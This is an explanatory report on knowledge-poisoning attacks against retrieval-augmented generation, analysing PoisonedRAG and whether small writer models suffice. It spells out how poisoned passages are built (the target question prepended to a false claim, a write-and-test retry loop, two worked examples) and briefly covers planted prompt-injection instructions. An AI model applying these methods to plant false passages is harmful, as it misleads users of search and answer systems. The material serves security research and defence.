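# How capable a language model an attacker needs to poison retrieval-augmented generation

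## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how poisoned passages mislead it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, which stops at some date and has gaps in specialised fields. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and showed that an operator can update the system's knowledge by replacing the document index, without retraining. Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all use some form of RAG.

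The same openness helps an attacker, because anyone who can add text to the collection can try to plant a passage that leads the model to a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing. In the research literature, the attacker usually has a second language model write that passage. How strong this second model has to be matters for defence, because if a small model that anyone can download is enough, no provider can refuse the request.

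### One question, from corpus to answer

Suppose a user asks a RAG system who the chief executive of OpenAI is. The system holds a *corpus*, the document collection from which it retrieves. Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the documents into passages; Lewis and colleagues cut the Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The question goes through an encoder too, and the *retriever* then scores every passage by how close its embedding lies to the question's. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, the attack that much later work takes as its starting point, write the score of a passage $T$ for a question $Q$ as

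$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)\big)$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the two encoders and Sim is usually the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, a question at (1, 2) scores 8 against a passage at (2, 3) and 1 against a passage at (3, −1).

The retriever returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores, often five. For the question about OpenAI, a passage recording that Sam Altman has led the company since 2019 should rank near the top, and one about Tim Cook taking over Apple, which shares some of the vocabulary, should rank lower. The system puts the $k$ passages and the question into one prompt, and the *reader model* writes the answer. The reader model can also use what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the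 answer. The retriever's score measures how similar a passage is to the question, not whether the passage is true or where it came from.

### False facts, corrupted training data and planted instructions

*Knowledge poisoning* means planting passages in a corpus so that a RAG system gives false answers. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a *target question* and a *target answer*, such as "Tim Cook" for the question above, and plants *poisoned passages* that link the two. The attacker controls only the *writer model*, which composes the passages. The outcome also depends on the retriever, which must select them from the corpus, and the reader model, which must then answer from them.

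Training-data poisoning is an older attack with a similar name. It corrupts the examples a model learns from, and the damage ends up in the model's weights. Zou and colleagues point out that this is hard to do when a system uses a retriever or language model released by a company such as Meta or Google. Knowledge poisoning needs no access to weights, although *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats, classes it as "data poisoning". Its effects are also largely reversible. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted five PoisonedRAG passages for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions with a Wikipedia corpus. The target answer newly appeared in 90 responses, and 87 of those no longer contained it once the passages were removed.

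Prompt injection is more closely related to knowledge poisoning, since it can enter through the same corpus. A prompt-injection passage contains an instruction to the reader model, while a knowledge-poisoning passage contains a false statement presented as ordinary evidence. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), a defence paper, makes the same distinction. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by where the attack first touches the system. It separates corpus poisoning (42 papers) from the exploitation of text already retrieved (one paper), though the attacks in some of the 42 also plant instructions.

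Planted instructions demand much less of the writer model than false facts do. Zou and colleagues built their prompt-injection comparison from one fixed sentence pattern, which takes no language model to fill in, and it still produced the target answer for 62% of their Natural Questions. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) even found instructions more effective. With full knowledge of the retriever, they succeeded on 97% of questions from the same dataset, against 64% for PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues argue that false facts are stealthier, because earlier work had shown that detectors catch planted instructions with few false alarms. A false fact in plain prose gives such detectors less to find, but a new one has to be written for every question.

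### The attacker in PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can add $N$ passages for each target question to a corpus of millions. $N$ is the *passage budget* and equals five by default. The attacker cannot read the corpus, inspect the reader model, or send it questions. The paper cites a conservative estimate that a malicious editor could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, which makes adding passages plausible. An insider could do the same to a company's files.

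The paper considers two levels of attacker access to the retriever. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker can neither see the retriever's parameters nor query it. In the *white-box* setting, the attacker has the parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a publicly available retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

Papers differ in what they allow a "black-box" attacker to do. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) defines one who can query the whole system and read its answers. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly allows queries to the reader model. An attacker with this access can plant a passage, see its effect and revise it. The attacker in PoisonedRAG has to get the passage right beforehand, using whatever models they have.

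That attacker knows the target question. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) instead assumes an attacker who has the retriever's parameters but doesn't know what users will ask, and who works from a sample of similar questions. Xu and colleagues classify 31 of their 64 attack papers as also seeking an effect across unknown future questions or records. They classify PoisonedRAG as an attack with fixed, known targets.

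### From the objective to two conditions

Let $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$ be the target questions and $R_1,\dots,R_M$ the target answers. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the clean corpus, $\Gamma$ the set of $M \times N$ poisoned passages, and $\mathcal{E}(Q;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ the $k$ passages that the retriever returns for $Q$ from the two together. The attacker looks for the $\Gamma$ that achieves

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\ \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\Big]$$

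The bracket equals 1 when the reader model gives the target answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of target questions that receive their target answers. This attacker cannot solve it directly, because it depends on a corpus they cannot read and a reader model they cannot run. Zou and colleagues therefore break it into parts for a single passage $P$.

A poisoned passage $P$ can influence the answer only if it is in $\mathcal{E}$, the set of $k$ passages retrieved for $Q$. This *retrieval condition* holds when at most $k-1$ other passages score higher than $P$. A white-box attacker can compute the score of $P$ but not the score it has to beat, because that depends on the unseen corpus. A black-box attacker can compute neither score.

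Once retrieved, $P$ shares the prompt with other passages, and the reader model must still answer $R$ for the attack to succeed. The attacker cannot know what the other passages will be, so Zou and colleagues instead require that the model answer $R$ when given $P$ alone as context. They call this the *generation condition* and argue that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

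The paper describes both conditions as necessary. The retrieval condition follows from the formula. The generation condition is a working rule, because passages that mislead only in combination would also satisfy the formula, but it fits nearly every case seen in practice. Dahal and Xiong looked for exceptions by building passages meant to produce the target answer only together with a genuine passage from the corpus. Of 311 candidates, seven behaved that way with Llama-3-8B as the reader model and none did with the larger Llama-3.1-70B. With five ordinary PoisonedRAG passages per question, one passage alone was enough to reproduce the target answer in all 96 successful attacks on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and in 91 of 92 on Natural Questions.

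It does not guarantee success, though. The same system produced the target string for 60 of 100 HotpotQA questions with one poisoned passage per question, and for 96 with five. Zou and colleagues suspect that the reader model can still find the right answer when most of the passages it reads are genuine.

The two conditions can also conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with simpler attacks on Natural Questions. They planted five texts per question and used Google's PaLM 2 as the reader model. In their results below, retrieval F1 is 1.00 when the retriever returns every planted text, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions that received the target answer.

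| Planted text | Retrieval F1 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Meaningless characters tuned to the retriever | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Text optimised against a language model, ignoring the retriever | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Instruction containing the question | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| False passage with no part added for retrieval | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Results for the writer model's false passages alone varied by dataset. On HotpotQA, the retriever returned 99% of them and the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.00. On MS-MARCO, whose corpus comes from web pages, it returned 36% and the ASR was 0.57. PoisonedRAG reduces this variation by adding text to each passage that helps the retriever find it, so the writer model only has to meet the generation condition.

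### What an attacker's capability consists of

One attacker may be stronger than another because its writer model is larger or better trained. Attackers with the same writer model may still differ in the aids they give it: worked examples in the prompt, repeated attempts with a check after each, a search over many candidate texts, or fine-tuning, which is further training on the task. Access to the retriever is a separate advantage, which helps the attacker get passages retrieved rather than make them misleading. A larger passage budget is also a separate advantage because it can fill more of the $k$ places and leave the reader model with less genuine text.

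By default, the PoisonedRAG attack uses GPT-4 to write five passages per question, with up to 50 attempts per passage and, in the black-box case, no access to the retriever. The limit on attempts rarely mattered, because GPT-4 needed only 1.2 to 2.7 on average, depending on the dataset.

Papers seldom isolate the writer model's contribution by varying it while holding everything else fixed. The comparison of black-box and white-box PoisonedRAG is fairly well controlled, but it varies the attacker's access to the retriever and keeps the writer and budget fixed. On Natural Questions with PaLM 2, white-box access raised retrieval F1 from 0.96 to 1.00, while the ASR stayed at 0.97. The same paper's test of weaker writers also gives those models two worked examples, so the model and the help it receives change together. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025)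 limits the attacker to one passage per question but also introduces a new way of composing it. *PURPOSE* (2026) fixes the corpus, the retriever, the reader models and a budget of one, but runs every attack "under its native specification", and even the target answers may differ between attacks. Its results therefore compare whole attack pipelines and cannot isolate the effect of the writer model.

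### How papers measure success

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer. Zou and colleagues measure it on 100 questions per dataset, each with one specific factual answer. With 100 questions, an ASR of 0.97 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.92 to 0.99, so a difference of two or three percentage points between writer models could easily be due to chance.

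Deciding whether an answer counts as the target answer is harder. Zou and colleagues count a success when the target answer appears anywhere in the output, a rule known as substring matching. When they judged the outputs by hand, the success rates were similar, at 0.92 compared with 0.97 by substring matching for GPT-4 as the reader model, and 0.98 compared with 0.97 for PaLM 2. Dahal and Xiong found a much wider gap. In their HotpotQA test with one poisoned passage, 60 of 100 answers contained the target string, but a language model used as a judge classified only 35 as endorsing it and nine more as uncertain. Without any attack, 17 answers contained the string.

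*PURPOSE* describes errors in the other direction, under a stricter rule that also requires the correct answer to be absent: an output that endorses the target fails the test if the correct answer happens to be part of the same string. Later papers have adjusted the definition in different ways:

- *InceptionRAG* (2026) keeps substring matching but also accepts paraphrases of the target answer.
- *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) uses a judge model and counts a success only when the retriever has returned the poisoned passage.

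A refusal counts as a failed attack under the usual definition of ASR. A defence can therefore bring ASR near zero by making the system decline most questions, as *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes.

Three further scores describe retrieval alone. If $m$ of the $k$ retrieved passages are poisoned, and the attacker planted $N$ for the question, then

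$$\text{precision}=\frac{m}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{m}{N},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2m}{k+N}$$

Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned, recall is the share of poisoned passages that are retrieved, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. All three are equal when the attacker plants as many passages as the retriever returns ($N=k$), as in the PoisonedRAG default. If the attacker plants one passage and the retriever returns it among five, recall is 1 but F1 is only 0.33, so a low F1 in a one-passage attack does not mean that the retrieval condition failed.

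Together, these scores help show where differences between papers' results come from. Black-box PoisonedRAG reaches an ASR of 0.97 on Natural Questions in the original paper and 0.62 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where GPT-4o-mini judges the answers. Retrieval F1 is 0.96 in both, so the poisoned passages were retrieved equally well and the gap must come from their wording, the reader model, the choice of questions or the judging. Munir and colleagues report an ASR of 0.67 on the same dataset, but they retrieved 50 passages per question, so the five poisoned ones made up at most a tenth of the passages given to the reader model. Reported ASR for the same attack varies so much that comparisons between writer models are reliable only within a single experimental set-up.

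## What the attacker's language model contributes to a poisoned passage

PoisonedRAG handles the conflict between the retrieval and generation conditions by building each poisoned passage from two pieces of text. Zou and colleagues write a passage as

$$P = S \oplus I$$

where $\oplus$ means joining two texts end to end. $S$ gets the passage retrieved, and $I$ carries the false claim. The attacker produces $I$ first, so that a model reading it alone gives the target answer. The attacker then adds an $S$ that brings the whole passage closer to the question without disturbing the claim. Only $I$ comes from the writer model.

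In the black-box setting, $S$ is the target question, so the attacker needs to know nothing about the retriever, and adding $S$ takes about a millionth of a second. This method worked about equally well with three retrievers, with ASRs of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 on Natural Questions when PaLM 2 was the reader model. A white-box attacker starts from the question and uses the retriever's parameters to replace words in it until the score rises. This takes about 26 seconds per passage and usually leaves $S$ garbled.

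The writer model's task is therefore small. It receives the question, the target answer and a length limit, 30 words by default, and returns a short statement from which the target answer follows. It needs no information about the retriever and doesn't have to find sources or produce a long argument. Zou and colleagues considered searching for $I$ by gradient descent instead, adjusting the text step by step using a reader model's parameters. They decided against it because those parameters are often secret, the method takes a lot of computation, and text tuned to one model often fails on others.

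### What each part achieves alone

The earlier comparison of attacks included each part planted alone. On Natural Questions, the question had an ASR of 0.03 and the claim 0.69, compared with 0.97 for the full passage. Most of the gap between the claim and the full passage comes from retrieval. With five passages planted and five retrieved, the claim's F1 of 0.48 means that poisoned text filled 2.4 of the five places on average. Adding the question to GPT-4's unchanged text raised that to 4.8. On HotpotQA, GPT-4's short claims were enough by themselves, with an ASR of 1.00.

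The question may also help a little with the generation condition. Zou and colleagues suspect this because the black-box attack sometimes beat the white-box one, for instance by 0.99 to 0.94 on HotpotQA, even though the retriever returned all the poisoned passages in both cases. They suspect the gap may also arise because the white-box attack's word replacements slightly damage the meaning. Moving the question from before the claim to after it made little difference on Natural Questions (0.96 against 0.97).

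The white-box half of the ablation is harder to interpret. On HotpotQA, the claim alone reached only 0.71, although the retriever returned 99% of the planted texts, as it did in the black-box half. Both versions of the algorithm write the claim in the same way, so the white-box and black-box figures should agree. The black-box results fit the rest of the paper better, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely much on their exact values.

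Corpus size also affects retrieval because more genuine documents compete for the same $k$ places. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which success fell as the corpus grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. Zou and colleagues, however, reached an ASR of at least 0.91 with PaLM 2 in corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Whatever the reason for the difference, a better writer model is not the obvious way to regain lost places, because poisoned passages in the black-box attack are retrieved mainly through the question copied into them.

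### Writing, testing and retrying

The attacker checks each claim before planting it, in a loop:

1. The writer model drafts $I$ from the question and the target answer.
2. The attacker gives the draft to the same model as its only context and asks it the target question.
3. If the model gives the target answer, the attacker keeps the draft. Otherwise the attacker discards it and asks for a new one with the same instructions.
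4. After $L$ failed drafts, the attacker keeps the last one anyway.

The loop runs separately for each of the five passages. It relies on randomness in the model's output, so Zou and colleagues set the *temperature*, the parameter that controls this randomness, to 1. At a temperature of zero, a retry would mostly return the draft that had just failed.

This attacker tests the claims on its own model because it cannot query the reader model. In the default experiment, GPT-4 writes and tests the claims, and PaLM 2 reads them. A pass therefore shows only that GPT-4 gave the target answer once when given that text alone. Another model might answer differently, and so might GPT-4 if it also saw genuine passages.

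The claims GPT-4 wrote also misled other models, with black-box ASR on Natural Questions ranging from 0.88 to 0.97 across eight readers. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 had the lowest ASR of the eight, at 0.93. It should have had the highest if passing the test mostly depended on quirks of GPT-4. The high rates may partly reflect how readily these models, all from 2023 or earlier, trusted retrieved text. Later attackers have tested their passages on much smaller models. *Confundo* (2026) uses a model with 0.6 billion parameters as a stand-in reader while preparing its passages, then attacks systems whose readers come from the same model family and from a different one.

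The table gives the mean number of queries GPT-4 needed per passage on each dataset, with two quantities calculated from it.

| Dataset | Mean queries per passage | Pass rate per draft, if constant | Model calls for five passages, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.62 | 0.62 | 16 |
| HotpotQA | 1.24 | 0.81 | 12 |
| MS-MARCO | 2.69 | 0.37 | 27 |

Every accepted passage takes at least one call to write and one to test. Two of the means are below 2, so the published figures evidently count only the writing calls, and the last column doubles them to include the testing calls. The pass rate is one divided by the mean, because a process that succeeds with probability $p$ on each try needs $1/p$ tries on average.

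Zou and colleagues also varied the limit $L$. The ASR was high with a single draft, rose somewhat as they allowed more, and levelled off at about ten. With $L=1$ the test has no effect, because the attacker plants the only draft whether it passes or not. GPT-4's unchecked first drafts were therefore good enough for most questions. The loop could help more when the attacker's model fails more often.

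### How far retries can replace quality

Suppose each draft passes the test with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $L$ drafts fail with probability $(1-p)^L$, so at least one passes with probability

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

A writer model with $p=0.6$ is close to GPT-4's average on Natural Questions. A hypothetical weaker one passes half as often:

| Drafts allowed ($L$) | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.3$ |
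|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 10 | >0.99 | 0.97 |

With three drafts, the weaker model is slightly more likely to produce a passing draft than the stronger model is with one. To raise that probability above 0.99, the weaker model needs 13 drafts and the stronger one needs six. The average difference is smaller because the attacker stops at the first passing draft, which takes the weaker model 3.3 drafts and the stronger one 1.7. Even a model whose drafts passed one time in twenty would produce a passing draft for 92% of passages within the default limit of 50. On this calculation, the main drawback of a weak writer model for the attacker is some extra computation.

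The calculation is too favourable to the weak model, because $p$ is not constant. Some false claims are easy to make convincing and others are hard. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at test problems, therefore gives each problem its own probability $p_i$ and averages over the problems:

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p_i)^L\big]$$

This average is never higher than the value the simple formula gives for the mean of the $p_i$. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) also notes that using the mean difficulty overstates what retries achieve, even when the attempts at each task are independent.

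The gap can be large. Suppose a weak writer model passes with probability 0.55 on half the questions and 0.05 on the other half, so its mean is still 0.3. With ten drafts per question, the attacker succeeds on 70% of questions, while the simple formula predicts 97%. Fifty drafts raise the success rate to 96%, and nearly all the remaining failures are on the hard questions.

How quickly retries reduce the failure rate depends on how many questions have a $p_i$ close to zero. With $p$ fixed at 0.3, about two more drafts halve the failure rate, however low it already is. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when enough problems have a success probability near zero, average success follows a power law in the number of attempts. Each halving of the failure rate then multiplies the number of attempts needed by $2^{1/\alpha}$, according to *When More Sampling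 Hurts* (2026), where a smaller $\alpha$ means more very hard problems. For each halving, the attacker must double the number of drafts at $\alpha=1$ and quadruple it at $\alpha=0.5$. Problems with a success probability of exactly zero stay unsolved however many attempts the attacker makes.

The means reported in PoisonedRAG are consistent with either pattern for false claims. GPT-4's mean of 2.69 drafts on MS-MARCO could come from a pass rate of 0.37 on every question, or from 97% of passages needing about 1.2 drafts and the other 3% using all 50. More retries would help in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

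The assumption that drafts are independent is a subtler idealisation. Fresh drafts from an unchanged prompt are close to independent for any one question, but an attacker who does not know in advance which questions are hard learns something from each failure. In the example with probabilities 0.55 and 0.05, a first draft has a 0.30 chance of passing. After one failure, the question is more likely to be a hard one, so the next draft's chance falls to 0.21. An attacker could counter this drop by changing the instructions after a failure, but PoisonedRAG's loop repeats them unchanged.

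### False passes

The formula gives the chance that a passage passes the attacker's test, but a passage that passes may still fail to mislead the system under attack. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a similar gap in programming. They had models of varying strength write many solutions to each task, kept those that passed a basic set of unit tests, and checked them against a far more thorough set. Solutions that passed the basic tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Retrying cannot lower the share of wrong solutions among those accepted, so some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

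The same ceiling applies to an attacker. Let $a$ be the probability that a claim which has passed the test also misleads the actual reader model. Leaving aside the failed drafts that the attacker plants at the limit, the chance of obtaining a working claim is

$$a\,\big[1-(1-p)^L\big]$$

which approaches $a$, not 1, as $L$ grows. To take invented values, suppose $a$ is 0.95 for a strong writer model and 0.80 for a weak one, with $p$ at 0.6 and 0.3 as before. A single draft from the strong model works with probability 0.57, and the weak model overtakes that with four drafts, at 0.61. But with three drafts the strong model reaches 0.89, which the weak one cannot reach with any number.

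Whether weaker writer models have a lower $a$ is uncertain. The programming result is only an analogy. Stroebl and colleagues used the same unit tests for every model, whereas in PoisonedRAG a weaker writer model is also a weaker tester. A tester that accepts any claim would pass some that a better reader model rejects, and one with poor reading comprehension might reject claims that would have worked. The attacker can avoid both problems by using different models for writing and testing. Planting five passages also makes a single false pass matter less.

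### How GPT-4's claims failed

Zou and colleagues traced their failed attacks to two causes. In some cases, the five retrieved passages included genuine ones, and the reader model answered from those. In others, GPT-4 had included the correct answer in the text it wrote to promote a wrong one.

One target question asked for the name of a chemical ion. GPT-4, the attacker's model, set its false claim in a fictional world with revised chemistry but also mentioned the ion's usual name. GPT-3.5, the reader model, answered with the usual name. In a similar case, GPT-4 wrote that in an alternate universe, another composer had replaced Andrew Lloyd Webber as the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*. The reader model, also GPT-4, repeated this but added that Lloyd Webber wrote the music in reality. Substring matching counted this attack as a success, but the human evaluation did not.

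The two faults occurred together in both examples. A text that presents its setting as imaginary is likely to compare it with the real one, and that comparison includes the correct answer. Fictional settings also appear among the paper's ordinary examples. When asked how old someone must be to buy a car, the reader model gave the target age but attributed it to four made-up places, which should make an attentive user suspicious.

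A poisoned passage can name the correct answer and still work. In another example, GPT-4's text mentioned the correct mineral but denied that it was the answer, and the reader model still gave the target answer. Some HotpotQA questions ask which of two people fits a description, so the correct name is already in the question. Mentioning the correct answer seems to weaken the attack when the text presents it as true, even if only outside the fiction.

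Zou and colleagues attribute the slipped-in answers to *parametric bias*, the tendency of a model to keep an answer from its training when that answer also appears in the text it is given. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), which introduced the term, measured the effect in the opposite case, using true documents and models that remembered something false. When the model's wrong answer appeared somewhere in the document, the model was 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep it. Blanking out that answer lowered the rate by at most 1.8 points. The effect exists but is small, and it is hardly needed to explain the failure over the ion, since the text gave the ion's usual name and a careful reader could have answered correctly from that alone.

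Neither paper compares how often different writer models make these mistakes, so what follows about weaker models is inference. PoisonedRAG gives the writer model the question and the target answer but not the correct answer, so any correct answer that appears in the passage must come from the model's training. A smaller model has learned fewer facts, so it should include the correct answer less often when the question is obscure. When the question is well known, it may include the correct answer more often than GPT-4, because it has learned that answer too and less reliably follows an instruction that contradicts it.

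Stronger models probably use fictional settings more often. These settings look like a compromise between following the instruction and avoiding a plain falsehood, which requires a model to recognise the claim as false and to have training that discourages stating it. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) used both GPT-4o and the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B to write false passages, under instructions that ruled out disclaimers, which suggests that caveats were expected from large and small models alike. The final dataset contains only the smaller model's passages, so that others could reproduce the work without a hosted model.

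Retries also affect the two faults differently. If a draft includes the correct answer, the testing model will often give that answer, and the loop discards the draft. A weaker writer model that makes this mistake more often therefore mainly needs more drafts. But a draft that sets the claim in an imaginary world can pass every time if the attacker's test, like the paper's ASR, only checks whether the target answer appears somewhere in the output. More drafts would not remove that fault, but a stricter check on the answer could.

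## The PoisonedRAG test of weaker models given two examples

Zou and colleagues tested whether the attack needs a model as strong as GPT-4 by having four other models write the poisoned texts: Google's PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, and Vicuna-7B, a chatbot built on a Meta model. All four, like GPT-4, belong to the 2023 generation. The paper calls PaLM 2 very powerful and gives its size as 540 billion parameters, so it hardly counts as weak. LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, with seven billion parameters each, are the real test of whether a weaker model is enough.

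Because these models were less capable, the researchers gave each of them two worked examples of the task. They kept the other default settings, with five passages planted per question, five retrieved, and PaLM 2 as the reader model. The 100 questions per dataset came from ten random draws of ten. The researchers still used GPT-4, but only to propose the target answers, which they checked by hand to make sure each was wrong. A real attacker would usually have a target answer in mind already.

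Each cell below gives the ASR, with retrieval F1 in brackets. GPT-4 worked without examples.

| Retriever access | Writer model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | GPT-4 | 0.97 (0.96) | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.91 (0.89) |
| Black-box | PaLM 2 | 0.99 (0.97) | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.91 (0.88) |
| Black-box | GPT-3.5 | 0.98 (0.95) | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.89 (0.84) |
| Black-box | Vicuna-7B | 0.95 (0.95) | 0.98 (1.00) | 0.90 (0.82) |
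| Black-box | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.92 (0.93) | 0.96 (0.99) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| White-box | GPT-4 | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.94 (1.00) | 0.90 (0.94) |
| White-box | PaLM 2 | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.96 (1.00) | 0.95 (0.97) |
| White-box | GPT-3.5 | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.96 (1.00) | 0.89 (0.95) |
| White-box | Vicuna-7B | 0.97 (0.99) | 0.99 (1.00) | 0.92 (0.95) |
| White-box | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.84 (0.89) |

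Zou and colleagues conclude that the attack also works when less powerful models write the poisoned texts. Vicuna-7B and GPT-4 both averaged 0.95 over the six conditions. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 0.90 and scored lower than GPT-4 in every condition except white-box HotpotQA.

Vicuna-7B did better than LLaMA-2-7B in all six comparisons, by as much as 11 points, although the two are the same size. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how well a model writes these passages. The PaLM 2 results may be slightly inflated. Each model tested its drafts on itself, and PaLM 2 was also the model under attack, so only its drafts were tested on the target.

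### What two examples give a weak writer

Few-shot prompting puts a few completed examples of a task in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Because a language model predicts how a text continues, a prompt with two completed examples and a third that lacks only its passage will most likely produce another passage of the same kind. Without examples, the model has to infer from an abstract instruction what sort of text would lead a reader to a given answer, which is harder for a small model.

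The two examples are each under 30 words long and assert a wrong answer to an easy factual question, one of them about a Nobel Prize. They don't hedge, mention the right answer or set the claim in an imaginary world. Some of GPT-4's passages failed because they did these things, so the examples may help a weak model avoid mistakes that GPT-4 made without examples. They also show that the task calls for a false statement, which may matter for a model trained to avoid making them. This explanation is inferred from the content of the examples, since Zou and colleagues say only that examples improve the performance of weaker models.

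PoisonedRAG uses the same two examples for every question in all three datasets, and an attacker could write them in a few minutes. A realistic attacker with a small model would therefore include examples, so the model's results with them matter more to a defender than its results without them.

### What the experiment leaves unseparated

Measuring the effect of the examples would require testing both a strong model and a weak one with and without them. The experiment tested only GPT-4 without examples and the weaker models with them. Vicuna-7B's 0.90 on MS-MARCO could mean that the examples raised it from, say, 0.60, or that it would have reached 0.90 anyway. GPT-4 might also have improved with examples, in which case the table understates its lead. The results show that a seven-billion-parameter model can write effective poisoned texts when given two examples, but not that it needed the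 examples or that they made up for a lack of capability.

The few-shot prompt also rewords the instruction and drops the 30-word limit. When Zou and colleagues varied that limit with GPT-4, neither the ASR nor retrieval changed much, and the two short examples already suggest a length. A small model may still write longer texts than GPT-4 would.

The published counts of queries per passage cover only GPT-4, so it is also unknown how many drafts the other models needed. The number can't be worked out from the attack success rate.

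### How much of LLaMA-2-7B's loss came from retrieval

On MS-MARCO, LLaMA-2-7B's black-box ASR was 12 points below GPT-4's, but its retrieval F1 was also lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.89. On average, 4.0 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, compared with 4.45 for GPT-4. Every black-box passage starts with the target question, so the difference in retrieval must come from the claims the models wrote after it. The retriever computes one embedding for the whole passage, and a long or off-topic claim moves that embedding away from the question's.

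Another result in the paper allows a rough estimate of what those lost places cost. Zou and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five and measured the ASR again. For the black-box attack on MS-MARCO, with GPT-4 as the writer, they found:

| Poisoned passages among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

If the lost places were spread evenly over the questions, a drop from an average of 4.45 poisoned passages per question to 4.0 would lower the ASR from about 0.96 to 0.93. If each question instead had either all five poisoned passages or none, the same drop would lower the ASR from 0.88 to 0.79. GPT-4's actual ASR of 0.91 is about three-fifths of the way from the even case to the uneven one, and the same position for LLaMA-2-7B gives roughly 0.84. On that estimate, worse retrieval accounts for six or seven of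 the 12 lost points, and less convincing claims account for the other five or six.

The white-box results are a check on this. In that attack, LLaMA-2-7B's F1 on MS-MARCO was 0.89, the same as GPT-4's in the black-box attack, but its ASR was 0.84, compared with GPT-4's 0.91. Retrieval doesn't explain this seven-point gap, but the garbled text that the white-box method adds may explain some of it. LLaMA-2-7B's weakness at writing misleading claims therefore probably lowered its ASR by about six points on MS-MARCO, the hardest dataset.

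### Sampling error with 100 questions

With 100 questions per writer, the gap between 0.91 and 0.79 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91\times 0.09}{100}+\frac{0.79\times 0.21}{100}}\approx 0.050$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.12, from about 0.02 to 0.22. The true loss could be anywhere from barely noticeable to nearly twice the measured one.

This formula treats the two sets of questions as separate samples, but both models probably wrote for the same 100 questions. If so, the width of the interval depends on how many failures they shared. GPT-4 failed on nine questions and LLaMA-2-7B on 21. The interval narrows to between 6 and 18 points if LLaMA-2-7B also failed on all nine of GPT-4's, and stays at about 2 to 22 if it failed on none of them. It excludes zero in both cases.

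However, this is the largest gap among 24, since the table compares four writers with GPT-4 under six conditions. Even if all the writers were equally good, about one comparison in 20 would look significant at this level. Pooling the three black-box results gives firmer evidence:

- LLaMA-2-7B succeeded on 267 of 300 questions and GPT-4 on 287, a difference of 6.7 points with an interval of 2 to 11.
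- Vicuna-7B succeeded on 283, a difference of 1.3 points with an interval from a gain of 2 to a loss of 5.

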